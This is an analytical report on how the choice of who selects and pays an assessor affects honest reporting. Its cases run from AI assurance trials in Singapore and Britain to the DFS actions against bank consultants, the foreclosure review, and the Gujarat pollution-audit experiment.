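The pilot had a better publication record than most commercial reviews. The foundation and IMDA released a main report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. There are as many case studies as deployers, so apparently no pairing was left out because its results were embarrassing. However, the foundation aimed to inform testing standards, lay the groundwork for an assurance market and improve testing software. It could do all of this without anyone judging whether an application was fit for use.

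IMDA and the foundation opened a successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as ongoing and open to companies that build or deploy generative AI applications. IMDA also drafted voluntary testing guidelines called the Starter Kit. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination (false statements presented as fact), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to inputs that an attacker designs to make the system misbehave.

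### How the choice of questions can decide a test

Once a firm and a tester are matched, they still have to decide what to test. For example, a bank might join a scheme like Singapore's with a chatbot that answers mortgage customers' questions using passages it finds in the bank's product documents. The bank and the tester might agree to focus on hallucination, and to fail the chatbot if more than 1% of its answers contradict the documents.

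The tester writes 300 questions, 200 about simple matters such as payment dates and 100 about charges for early repayment. The bank's mortgage staff mark the answers and find one error on the simple questions (0.5%) and five on early repayment (5%). Six of the 300 answers are wrong (2%), and the chatbot fails.

Suppose the bank had persuaded the tester beforehand that customers rarely ask about early repayment, and the test had 280 simple questions and only 20 hard ones. At the same error rates, the tester would expect 2.4 wrong answers, or 0.8%, and the chatbot would probably pass. The bank may well be right, but the tester might agree to the change because the argument is good or because the bank is a possible client, and the report would look the same either way. Reporting the two error rates separately would help, because a customer who asks about early repayment has a 5% chance of getting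 a wrong answer whatever the mix of questions in the test.

The bank also has influence over the marking. A news item on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that IMDA and the foundation concluded from the pilot that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For a mortgage chatbot, many of the people who know the right answers work for the bank. A tester can limit the bank's influence by having its own staff re-mark a sample against the product documents.

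### AI Live Testing in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, proposed a trial called AI Live Testing in April 2025. Respondents said that AI projects often stall after a successful prototype because firms lack skills or are unsure what the rules require. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) also records doubts about when a system is ready, such as whether its accuracy should be 90% or 95%, and whether it is enough for it to do as well as the staff who do the job now.

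An FCA panel chooses the participants. Three of the seven companies in the first group, which started in October 2025, are banks: NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Scottish Widows, the pensions and insurance arm of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both the first group and the second, which began testing in April 2026. The second group's eight members also include Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference agency Experian (FCA, 2026). Their projects include support for people choosing investments, AI agents that make payments, and detection of money laundering.

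The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. But Advai does not do what the testing firms did in Singapore. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the participating firm tests its own system, in three phases:

1. In the discovery phase, the firm discusses the system with specialists in regulation and in AI testing. They cover its purpose, design and governance, and identify the main risks.

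2. Next comes framework validation. The specialists evaluate the firm's approach to testing before and after launch, its safeguards and its plan for monitoring. They judge this approach largely by how well it addresses the risks from the first phase.

3. The firm then runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The participants evaluate the findings jointly, and the FCA may ask the firm to share its monitoring data.

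Before launch, the outsiders review the tests that the firm has already run and its plans for further tests. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is first-party testing with outside reviewers. The FCA states that the trial does not seek to cover AI auditing or technical certification, so a bank that completes it has no grounds to tell customers that its system passed.

The firm and the FCA share control of the scope. The firm proposes the system, so it can offer one it expects to do well. The FCA can reject the proposal, and may turn away systems for marketing or human resources because it wants uses that matter to financial services.

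The FCA alone chose Advai, and it also pays the company. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), 14 companies submitted tenders, which the FCA judged 70% on quality and 30% on cost. It pays Advai monthly in arrears. A contract record from the Cabinet Office (2026) lists the original price as £280,560 before tax. The price rose to £374,080 in May 2026, when the FCA extended the work to 18 September. The two groups have 15 places between them, so the higher price comes to about £25,000 a place. That also has to cover research and help with publications, so the budget is better suited to reviewing a bank's tests than to repeating them.

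Little is public about the trial's results. The FCA planned to publish its evaluation towards the end of 2026 but has postponed it to the first quarter of 2027. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn partly from the trial and partly from its supervision of firms and other contacts with the industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the collection's three subjects as the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance, and operational resilience. Firms can use the collection to improve their practice, but it does not replace an evaluation of the trial.

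### The tester's next contract

Both schemes weaken the client-pays model. In Singapore, the foundation matched companies with testers, which made it harder for a company to search privately for a lenient one. The British scheme goes further because no participating bank can dismiss Advai or withhold its fee.

The tester may still hope that the company will hire it later. Suppose the tester expects a 30% chance of a £100,000 contract if its report is favourable and a 10% chance if it is critical. A critical report then costs the tester an average of £20,000 in lost business. Public funding for the trial does not change this figure, because the money at stake comes from the next contract.

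The figure could also be negative. A bank's risk committee might prefer to hire a tester that has shown it can find faults, in which case criticism would help a tester win contracts. Much depends on whether that committee or the department that wants to launch the product awards the next contract.

When IMDA launched Singapore's pilot, it said the project would grow the local and international markets for third-party assurance, so later sales are part of the purpose. The companies that took part are obvious first customers for the testers they met there. A government that wants a testing industry has good reason to introduce them, but the introductions also give each tester a motive to keep its partner happy.

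Advai has a similar interest, because it sells testing and assurance for AI and the banks it meets through the FCA are potential clients. Advai (2025) announced its role in the trial as a way to shape best practice in the industry. According to the FCA's notices, the regulator prepared a conflicts-of-interest assessment for the contract, but the Cabinet Office record marks it "Not published". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Advai is allowed to sell its services to NatWest or Barclays next year, or what it must disclose if it does. Advai's staff sign confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops and systems, which protects the banks' secrets but does not restrict future sales.

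Banning testers from working for a matched company for, say, two years would deal with the problem directly, but it would be expensive for small testers. Advai is a small or medium-sized company, as were six of the seven bidders that reached the final stage, and the trial includes six large or well-known banking groups whose business would be a serious loss to such a company. A cheaper measure would be to publish any contract that a tester signs with a matched company within two years of the trial, so that readers could discount the report if they saw fit. The organiser could also have another firm repeat a few randomly chosen tests, so that a lenient tester might be caught.

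Public bodies have interests of their own. The FCA selects projects partly for their potential to contribute to economic growth, and Ed Towers, who heads its data science unit, calls trust in AI "integral" to faster adoption (Towers, 2026). The FCA pays Advai, so Advai has a reason to help the trial look successful. This pressure is probably weaker than it would be if a bank were paying, because a regulator also suffers if a system it helped to launch harms customers.

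The FCA may also end up reviewing its own work, because it advises a bank on how to test a system and may later have to decide whether the bank tested that system properly. Respondents to the consultation wanted the trial kept separate from supervision. Separation would make it easier for banks to admit problems, but supervisors could not make a bank fix a problem they never heard about.

### The firms that stay away

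To enter AI Live Testing, a firm must already have a well-developed system, have identified its risks and have done some testing. It must also show that principles of good governance influenced the design. The FCA has good reason to set these conditions, because the trial exposes real customers to the system. But the conditions also screen out careless firms, where an outside tester would be most likely to find problems.

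Relying on volunteers could distort the results substantially. In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms with one AI system each, 20 firms are careful and volunteer for a trial. If 10% of their systems have a serious defect, the trial finds two. If the rate among the other 80 firms is 40%, the rate for the whole industry is 34%, more than three times what the trial suggests. The FCA tries to include both small and large firms, but this doesn't remove the bias if the volunteers of both sizes are careful firms.

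Neither scheme has a comparison group of similar firms that launched similar systems without outside help. If the banks in AI Live Testing have few problems, Advai's advice may be the reason, or the banks may already have been well run. The FCA also expected each group's live tests to last only about six months, but a borrower whose loan an AI system approves in the first month may not default until the following year.

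Volunteers also cooperate, and the FCA admits only firms willing to share findings openly. Such a trial gives no evidence of how a tester would behave towards a bank that withheld records, disputed every finding or pressed for a more favourable report.

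## When banks' independent consultants were not independent

US regulators have often relied on consultants chosen and paid by the banks under investigation, which have more to hide than volunteers do. When the OCC finds a serious problem at a bank, it can order the bank to hire an independent consultant to find out how far the problem extends. Its deputy chief counsel told a Senate subcommittee that it did this in about 190 of its 600 formal enforcement actions from 2008 to 2012 (*Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano*, 2013). The regulator can object to the bank's choice, but the bank is still the client. Ashton, testifying for the Federal Reserve at the same hearing, said such consultants "work for the organization that retained them" (*Independent Consultants*, 2013).

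Between 2013 and 2015, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises state-licensed banks, took action against three consulting firms over reports on bank payments that may have broken US sanctions. The cases did not involve AI, but the drafts, emails and sworn testimony that DFS obtained show in unusual detail how a client can change a report.

### Deloitte drops a recommendation

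Foreign banks usually route dollar payments through a bank or branch in New York, where software screens the payment messages for sanctioned countries, people and companies. Standard Chartered, a British bank, got around this screening for Iranian clients. Its staff deleted identifying details from the messages (wire stripping) or used cover payments, in which the message to New York left out the parties' details.

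In October 2004, before regulators knew about this, Standard Chartered signed an agreement with New York State and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York over other weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls. The agreement required the bank to hire a consultant to review its New York branch's activity from July 2002 to October 2004 for anything suspicious. The bank chose Deloitte, which was to report its findings to the regulators.

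Deloitte had drafted a recommendation that discussed how banks could manipulate cover payment messages to evade controls. According to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*, DFS found that Deloitte removed it from the final report mainly because Standard Chartered objected. DFS's *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) against the bank quotes an October 2005 email in which a Deloitte partner called the material "too much and too politically sensitive for both SCB and Deloitte" and said he had therefore drafted "the watered-down version". By DFS's account, the report helped persuade the regulators to lift the agreement in 2007.

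In the order, DFS alleged that Deloitte had apparently aided the bank's deception. DFS did not repeat that allegation in its 2013 settlement with Deloitte's financial advisory unit. It found no evidence that the unit had known of the bank's alleged violations or helped to conceal them, a finding Deloitte stressed publicly. If DFS was right, Deloitte deprived regulators of a useful warning without knowing what it might have exposed.

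### PwC reverses its own statement

The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU) hired PwC to review its past dollar payments involving sanctioned countries. In an announcement, the bank describes the review as part of a voluntary investigation in 2007 and 2008. PwC's report went to regulators.

PwC discovered that a bank manual told employees how to keep payments for Iran and other sanctioned countries from attracting attention. PwC's draft quoted these instructions, according to a New York Times article that Business Standard carried. PwC also wrote that if it had known about the instructions, it would have "used a different approach" and recommended a forensic review of the bank's wire transfers from the start.

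The bank asked PwC to remove that statement, and PwC agreed. PwC replaced it with wording that the bank's lawyers had virtually dictated, according to Posner's (2014) account of the settlement. The new text stated that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data and that PwC's method was appropriate. PwC also removed the English translation of the instructions, according to Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014).

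PwC replaced a warning that the whole review might have missed something with an assurance that it had not. DFS settled with the bank for $250 million in 2013. After DFS learned what the bank had told PwC to hide, the bank paid another $315 million in 2014, according to a court filing by the New York State Department of Financial Services (2018). PwC said its report had disclosed the relevant facts, according to the Associated Press' *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M in bank case* (2014).

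### Promontory anticipates an objection

Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm, used its reputation for independence to win business. Its chief operating officer testified that law firms recommended it because its brand "stands for more independence than theirs does". In April 2010, Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory to search the bank's records for transactions with sanctioned countries and people. The firm reported to the regulators as well as to the bank. It earned $54.5 million from this project, and $12.4 million from other work for Standard Chartered between 2007 and 2014. The New York State Department of Financial Services relied partly on Promontory's findings when it settled with the bank for $340 million in 2012.

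DFS's *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) describes many changes that made the findings sound milder. A draft said that certain transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities". One of the bank's lawyers found this alarming, and the final report said that they "may be of interest to the authorities". The bank's outside lawyers also asked for a "more bland" title on a slide about 77 payments that might have broken sanctions, and Promontory supplied one.

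In March 2011, the bank asked Promontory not to name certain branches, because US authorities might then ask questions that the bank would have to put to those branches. Promontory deleted the names, along with the number and value of the dollar payments each branch had sent to New York. An analyst testified that the firm did so to avoid wasting time arguing with the bank.

Promontory apparently made another omission without being asked. It had prepared timelines of potential violations at Standard Chartered, and it included those for the Jersey operation, which showed a decline. In Dubai, potential violations had increased more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. After an analyst warned colleagues to expect "strong pushback" from the bank and its lawyers against such "painful information", Promontory left the Dubai timelines out of its January 2011 report.

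While Promontory prepared reports for the regulators, it also gave the bank's lawyers arguments for treating fewer transactions as violations. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat. Self-interest was also visible when one analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish the project without damaging the firm's relationship with the bank.

Some of the edits are defensible. The bank's lawyers had Promontory stop using the label "potential violations" for one category of payments. Promontory's staff testified that, according to those lawyers, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions disliked the word, and that a consultant should not make legal judgments. That argument is reasonable, although Promontory's own project plans used the phrase throughout. A critic at the Export Law Blog considers the whole case overreach by DFS and stresses that Promontory had changed some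 words. This criticism does not account for the missing branch data or the Dubai timelines, from which the regulators would have learned something new.

According to the Sanctions Association, Promontory maintained that DFS had misconstrued its work and that its reports contained no substantive errors. But a report without errors can still mislead by omission. A Promontory managing director testified that he had understood a request for a more "sterile" title to mean a "factually accurate" one, and DFS did not believe him.

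### What the firms paid and what they admitted

All three firms settled. Deloitte paid $10 million, and its financial advisory unit accepted a one-year suspension from consulting at institutions that DFS regulates. PwC paid $25 million. For 24 months, it could not take new engagements that required DFS to approve its advisory unit as an independent consultant or to release confidential information, according to Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*. Promontory paid $15 million and agreed that for six months it would not take new engagements that required confidential DFS information. Two weeks earlier, DFS had said it intended to refuse the firm such information until further notice.

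These exclusions were less severe than they sound. PwC would still do "plenty of work helping banks comply with regulators" (Gandel, 2014, *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored*), and Promontory could continue its existing engagements. Promontory paid just over a quarter of its revenue from the project, which may or may not have exceeded its profit.

The firms admitted little in their settlements. According to the central sentence of the PwC settlement, quoted in Going Concern's *New York Regulator Didn’t Find Statements by Supposed Objective PwC Director to*, the work lacked the objectivity, integrity and autonomy "now required" of consultants. Promontory accepted in its agreement of 18 August 2015, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, that some of its actions did not meet the department's "current requirements". Both statements refer to standards at the time of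 settlement, so neither concedes that the firm broke a rule that applied when it did the work. The Deloitte agreement was more direct, though on a separate matter. It stated that the firm had violated state banking law and its own policies by giving Standard Chartered confidential information from other client banks, according to the Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte’s bank consulting* (2013).

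Three cases that a regulator chose to pursue don't show how often consultants soften their reports. Consultants paid by banks also report findings that the banks don't welcome. Stipano testified that, over ten years, reviews of past transactions under OCC orders had led banks to file or amend thousands of reports of suspicious activity, covering about $23 billion. Nobody knows how much more the consultants would have reported if someone else had paid them.

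### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures, to hire consultants to examine their files (Evans, *Foreclosure Review*, 2013). The number of servicers later rose to 16. The consultants were to identify borrowers who had suffered financial harm from a servicer's errors during a two-year period. More than four million borrowers were eligible.

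The servicers chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval. According to Ashton, the Federal Reserve's guiding principle was that no firm should evaluate its own earlier work for a bank. Under that principle, a firm with other ties to a bank, such as having advised it on its computer systems, could still review its mortgages. Many members of Congress objected to the use of firms that had previously worked for the same banks, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Better Markets. Deloitte examined JPMorgan Chase's foreclosures, according to Ryan (2013), a Deloitte partner. Promontory and PwC also took part in the review and were questioned about it at the hearing recorded in *Senator Warren Questions Consultants On Illegal Foreclosures* (2013).

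The review cost the banks about $2 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation commentary *Feds Foreclose on $2 Billion Consultants’ Bill* (Katz, 2013). Many of the consultants had "barely made a dent" in the files, according to the press report *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed the foreclosure review's problems on the complexity of the work, overly broad guidance from the regulators, and too little monitoring of whether consultants were consistent with one another (*Foreclosure Review*, 2013). A borrower at one bank might therefore qualify for compensation for an error that another bank's consultant would have passed over. These faults would have hampered even consultants with no ties to the banks, so the foreclosure review is weaker evidence of bias than the New York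 cases. It does show that approving each consultant's independence is not enough if the task is poorly defined.

In January 2013, the regulators began replacing the file reviews with payments. All but one of the servicers eventually switched, agreeing to provide $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, just under $900 each on average (HousingWire's *Mortgage servicing foreclosure review faults subpar regulation*). They also promised $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures. The regulators said the reviews were delaying compensation and had become too expensive. The Huffington Post's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'* used a draft of GAO's report to suggest another likely reason, that the reviews were too flawed to be reliable. Stipano conceded that the OCC had underestimated the scale and complexity of the work and had not planned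 it properly. In 2014, GAO concluded that the regulators had settled based on incomplete information. A comprehensive review could have delivered another $1.5 billion to borrowers, according to the Wall Street Journal.

### New York's code and the OCC's standards

DFS used its 2013 settlement with Deloitte to introduce a code of conduct. The code applies when a bank hires an independent consultant under an agreement with DFS or an order from it. Accounting Today sets out the main terms:

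- The bank and the consultant disclose all the work that the consultant has done for the bank in the previous three years.
- Their contract requires the consultant to base its conclusions on its own judgment.
- The final report lists the bank's employees who substantively reviewed or commented on drafts.
- The consultant tells DFS about any disagreement with the bank over a material matter.
- Both keep records of recommendations that the bank did not adopt, and give them to DFS.
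- The consultant meets DFS at least once a month, and the two may talk without the bank present.

A list of people who commented on a draft does not show what they asked for. The 2015 settlement with Promontory is better on this point because it requires the firm to document every change it makes to a report for DFS at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers, but the settlement binds only Promontory.

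The code also covers less than the problem that prompted it. It would have applied to Deloitte's review, which an agreement with the regulators required, but probably not to PwC's, which PwC's client describes as voluntary. It probably would not have applied to Promontory's either, because Standard Chartered's lawyers commissioned that review more than two years before the bank's 2012 settlement with DFS.

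Federal regulators had no comparable standards when they testified in April 2013, and Senator Sherrod Brown urged them to follow New York, according to American Banker. The OCC already considered a proposed consultant's past and present ties to the bank and often reviewed the contract before work began. In November 2013, it issued written standards for vetting and overseeing consultants that enforcement actions require banks to hire.

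The OCC has much less power over the consultants themselves. To penalise an outside contractor, it must prove knowing or reckless misconduct that caused a bank significant harm or was likely to. In 2008, a federal appeals court also held that the OCC had no jurisdiction over Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that a bank had hired under an agreement with the OCC, because the firm's audit was not part of the "business of banking". Stipano asked Congress to make it easier to bring cases against contractors. A firm that reviewed a bank's AI model could argue that its work, too, was not part of the business of banking.

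### Section 166 reviews in Britain

British regulators can choose a bank's reviewer themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a lawyer. The regulator can either make the firm hire someone the regulator has nominated or approved, which resembles the American practice, or appoint the skilled person directly. The firm pays in both cases.

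Promontory gave way in the argument over Standard Chartered's branches because it did not want to spend time fighting its client. If DFS had hired Promontory directly, Promontory could have refused the bank's request with little immediate harm to itself, and deleting the data would have meant withholding it from its own client.

Like the testers in the Singaporean and British trials, a reviewer appointed by the regulator may still hope for later work from the bank. Direct appointment would not have fixed the foreclosure review either, because the regulators' own instructions were at fault. In a field experiment on auditors, economists have tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an examiner.

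### When a bank orders an AI review voluntarily

None of these arrangements covers a bank that decides on its own to hire a firm to review a supplier's loan model. The bank is not acting under an order from DFS or the OCC, and section 166 applies only when a regulator decides to use it. DFS could exclude consultants because state law lets it control their access to confidential supervisory information. According to Accounting Today, virtually all consulting work at regulated institutions requires that information. A reviewer who needs only the supplier's documents and the bank's loan records might be an exception.

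The voluntary review has one advantage over the New York cases, where each bank paid for a report on its own conduct that would be read by an authority able to fine it. A bank considering a supplier's model pays for a report on another company, so any pressure on the reviewer is more likely to come from the lending department than from the bank as a whole. But if the bank expects to show the report to its supervisor, it has some of the same reasons as Standard Chartered to prefer mild wording.

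A bank can copy the New York terms into its contract with the reviewer. Here is how two of the terms would deal with changes to a review of the earlier loan model, the one that fails for self-employed borrowers, if the risk committee received the records that DFS would have received:

| Change to the report | New York's code | A log of changes the client suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The lending department has "fails for self-employed applicants" changed to "performance varies by group" | Shows who commented, but not the change | Shows the change |
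| The department has the default rates for self-employed borrowers deleted | Shows who commented; a material disagreement must be reported | Shows the deletion |
| The reviewer drops advice not to use the model for the self-employed, because the department objects | Should show the rejected advice | Shows the deletion |
| The reviewer leaves out the self-employed results, expecting an objection | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |

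The log has to cover conversations as well as written comments. Standard Chartered's lawyers gave their instruction about "potential violations" on a telephone call.

The last row is the Dubai problem. A record of the client's requests can't solve it, because the client never made a request. The bank can make such an omission visible by agreeing in advance which results the report must contain. If the contract requires predicted and actual defaults for each type of borrower, anyone on the risk committee who compares the report with the contract will see that the row for the self-employed is missing and ask why.

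## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The New York settlements do not show whether a different arrangement would have produced more honest reports. To find that out, someone has to repeat the auditors' measurements and compare the two sets of results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

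### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a High Court order has required the most polluting kinds of factory in Gujarat to submit an outside audit every year. The factories in the study chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

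The scheme's written rules were strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

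### The four changes

The economists worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.

2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

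3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings it would cover.

4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

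Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. The re-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just under the limit because factories were spending only enough to comply, the re-checks would have shown the same cluster.

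Across all the pollutants, 56% of re-check readings met the legal limits, but auditors under the old rules reported that about 85% did. Duflo and colleagues use this gap of 29 percentage points as their measure of false reports of compliance. The gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

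Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by honest firms joining the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed out.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The economists attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so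 a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the average reduction depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the economists capped the top 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

### Which change made the difference?

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they argue that some would do little alone. An auditor paid a higher fee without re-checks could simply keep the extra money. Re-checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. A randomly assigned auditor would still skimp on measurements if the fee did not cover their cost.

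The accuracy bonus began a year after the other new rules, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would give, because something else could have changed at the same time.

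Italy has tried something closer to random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. From December 2012, as each auditor's term ended, a computer drew the successor from a public list, while the national rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Towns with randomly drawn auditors spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax. But the reform also nearly ended reappointment, which 57% of auditors had previously obtained, and brought in many auditors new to the work.

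However, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* that towns' reported surpluses fell after the same reform. They interpret this as greater honesty, because in central and southern Italy the digits in the accounts also looked less like invented numbers. The two studies define the surplus differently and use different comparison towns, which may explain why they disagree. Nobody re-checked the accounts the way the engineering colleges re-checked the smoke in Gujarat, so a larger surplus could mean better management, and a smaller one could mean more truthful accounts of the same management.

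### When it pays to soften a report

Suppose a bank hires an assurer to examine a loan model, and the assurer finds a serious defect. Softening the report pays if:

future profit at risk × rise in the chance of dismissal > chance of detection × penalty

The left side is the assurer's expected loss from being honest. Suppose it expects £800,000 in profit from the bank's future contracts, and an honest report would raise the chance of losing them from 10% to 60%. The expected loss is then £800,000 × 0.5 = £400,000. The right side is the expected cost of dishonesty. If there is a 5% chance that someone will discover the softened report, and discovery would cost the assurer £2 million in fines and compensation, the expected penalty is £100,000. Because this is less than £400,000, a firm that cared only about money would soften the report.

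Random assignment reduces the left side of the inequality, and re-checks increase the right side:

| Arrangement | Expected gain from softening | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The bank chooses the assurer | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Random assignment | £0 | £100,000 |
| Re-checks that raise the chance of detection to 25% | £400,000 | £500,000 |
| Both | £0 | £500,000 |

Random assignment looks sufficient in the table only because the inequality leaves out the cost of the examination. If a thorough examination costs £150,000 more than a superficial one, an assigned assurer on a fixed fee can save that much by doing the superficial one, which is more than the expected penalty of £100,000. Its report will then miss defects even though it has no wish to please the bank. Adding re-checks to random assignment raises the expected penalty to £500,000, which makes the thorough examination worth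 doing.

Assignment also does not reduce the left side to zero if the assurer, like the testers in the Singaporean and British trials, can hope to sell the bank other work later. A central pool prevents the bank from delaying or reducing the audit fee, but the bank can still buy other services from the assurer.

The penalty also has to be credible. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but the threat meant little while hardly anyone examined their reports.

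### Auditors with a reputation to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave the classic argument that the client-pays model can work without such reforms. An auditor risks losing all its clients if one dishonest report comes to light, so a large auditor, with more clients to lose, has more reason to be honest than a small one.

In the example, suppose the assurer has 20 other clients, each worth £800,000 in future profit, and would lose half of them in a scandal. If it were caught softening the report, it would lose £8 million in future profit and pay the £2 million penalty. A 5% chance of losing £10 million is an expected cost of £500,000, which exceeds the £400,000 gain from softening. A specialist with two other clients would lose one of them, worth £800,000, so its expected cost would be £140,000 and it would still gain by softening the report.

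Studies of financial audits partly support DeAngelo. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in potential financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive if it was one of their larger clients. An auditor that mainly feared losing fees would have gone easier on larger clients. *The Relationship between Auditor Accuracy and Auditor Size* (Lennox, 1998) found that large auditors were more accurate than small ones. But Lennox found no evidence that auditors lost clients or had to lower their fees after being criticized. He concluded that large auditors are more careful because they have more money to lose in lawsuits.

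If Lennox is right, the calculation should leave out the £8 million in lost business, and softening the report is profitable again unless the legal penalty is larger. Small assurers are a particular worry, because a firm with assets of £300,000 cannot pay a £2 million penalty. At a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most £15,000, excluding any lost business.

Credit ratings are a harder test for DeAngelo's argument. Rating agencies get most of their revenue from the companies that issue the debt they rate. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) found that agencies in India gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought other services from them. Those issuers defaulted more often, so the higher ratings did not reflect lower risk. Both effects grew with the amount the issuer paid. Concern for reputation did not prevent this bias, although it may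 have kept it from being worse.

Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the re-checks found. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, though with so few firms the difference could be chance. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide, while dirtier plants bought cheap and inaccurate audits. Reputation therefore supported a few honest firms but did not fix the wider market, since the dirtier plants had little reason to hire the strict auditors they needed.

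### Who else could pay?

Whoever can cut off an assurer's income can influence its work, so changing the payer often replaces one bias with another:

| Who pays | Who can cut off the income | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The client, which also chooses the assurer | The client | Towards leniency |
| Users of the report | The users | Towards the result they want |
| A common pool, with assigned assurers | Whoever runs the pool | Towards too little work, unless someone re-checks it |
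| A regulator | The regulator | Towards the regulator's policy |
| An insurer | The insurer | Towards the losses it covers, and away from others |
| Philanthropists | The donors | Towards the donors' concerns |

If clients continue to pay their auditors, the mildest remedy is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality, and note that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Readers who know about the dependence can give a report less weight, but they have to guess how much less.

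Users who pay for a report sometimes want it to be favourable, even though they suffer if it is wrong. Fazeli (2020) studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must set aside more capital to hold risky bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield while setting aside less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, but that scrutiny by the rated company's own investors can counteract this. A bank that pays for a review of a supplier's model is in a similar position if its lending department has already decided to buy the model.

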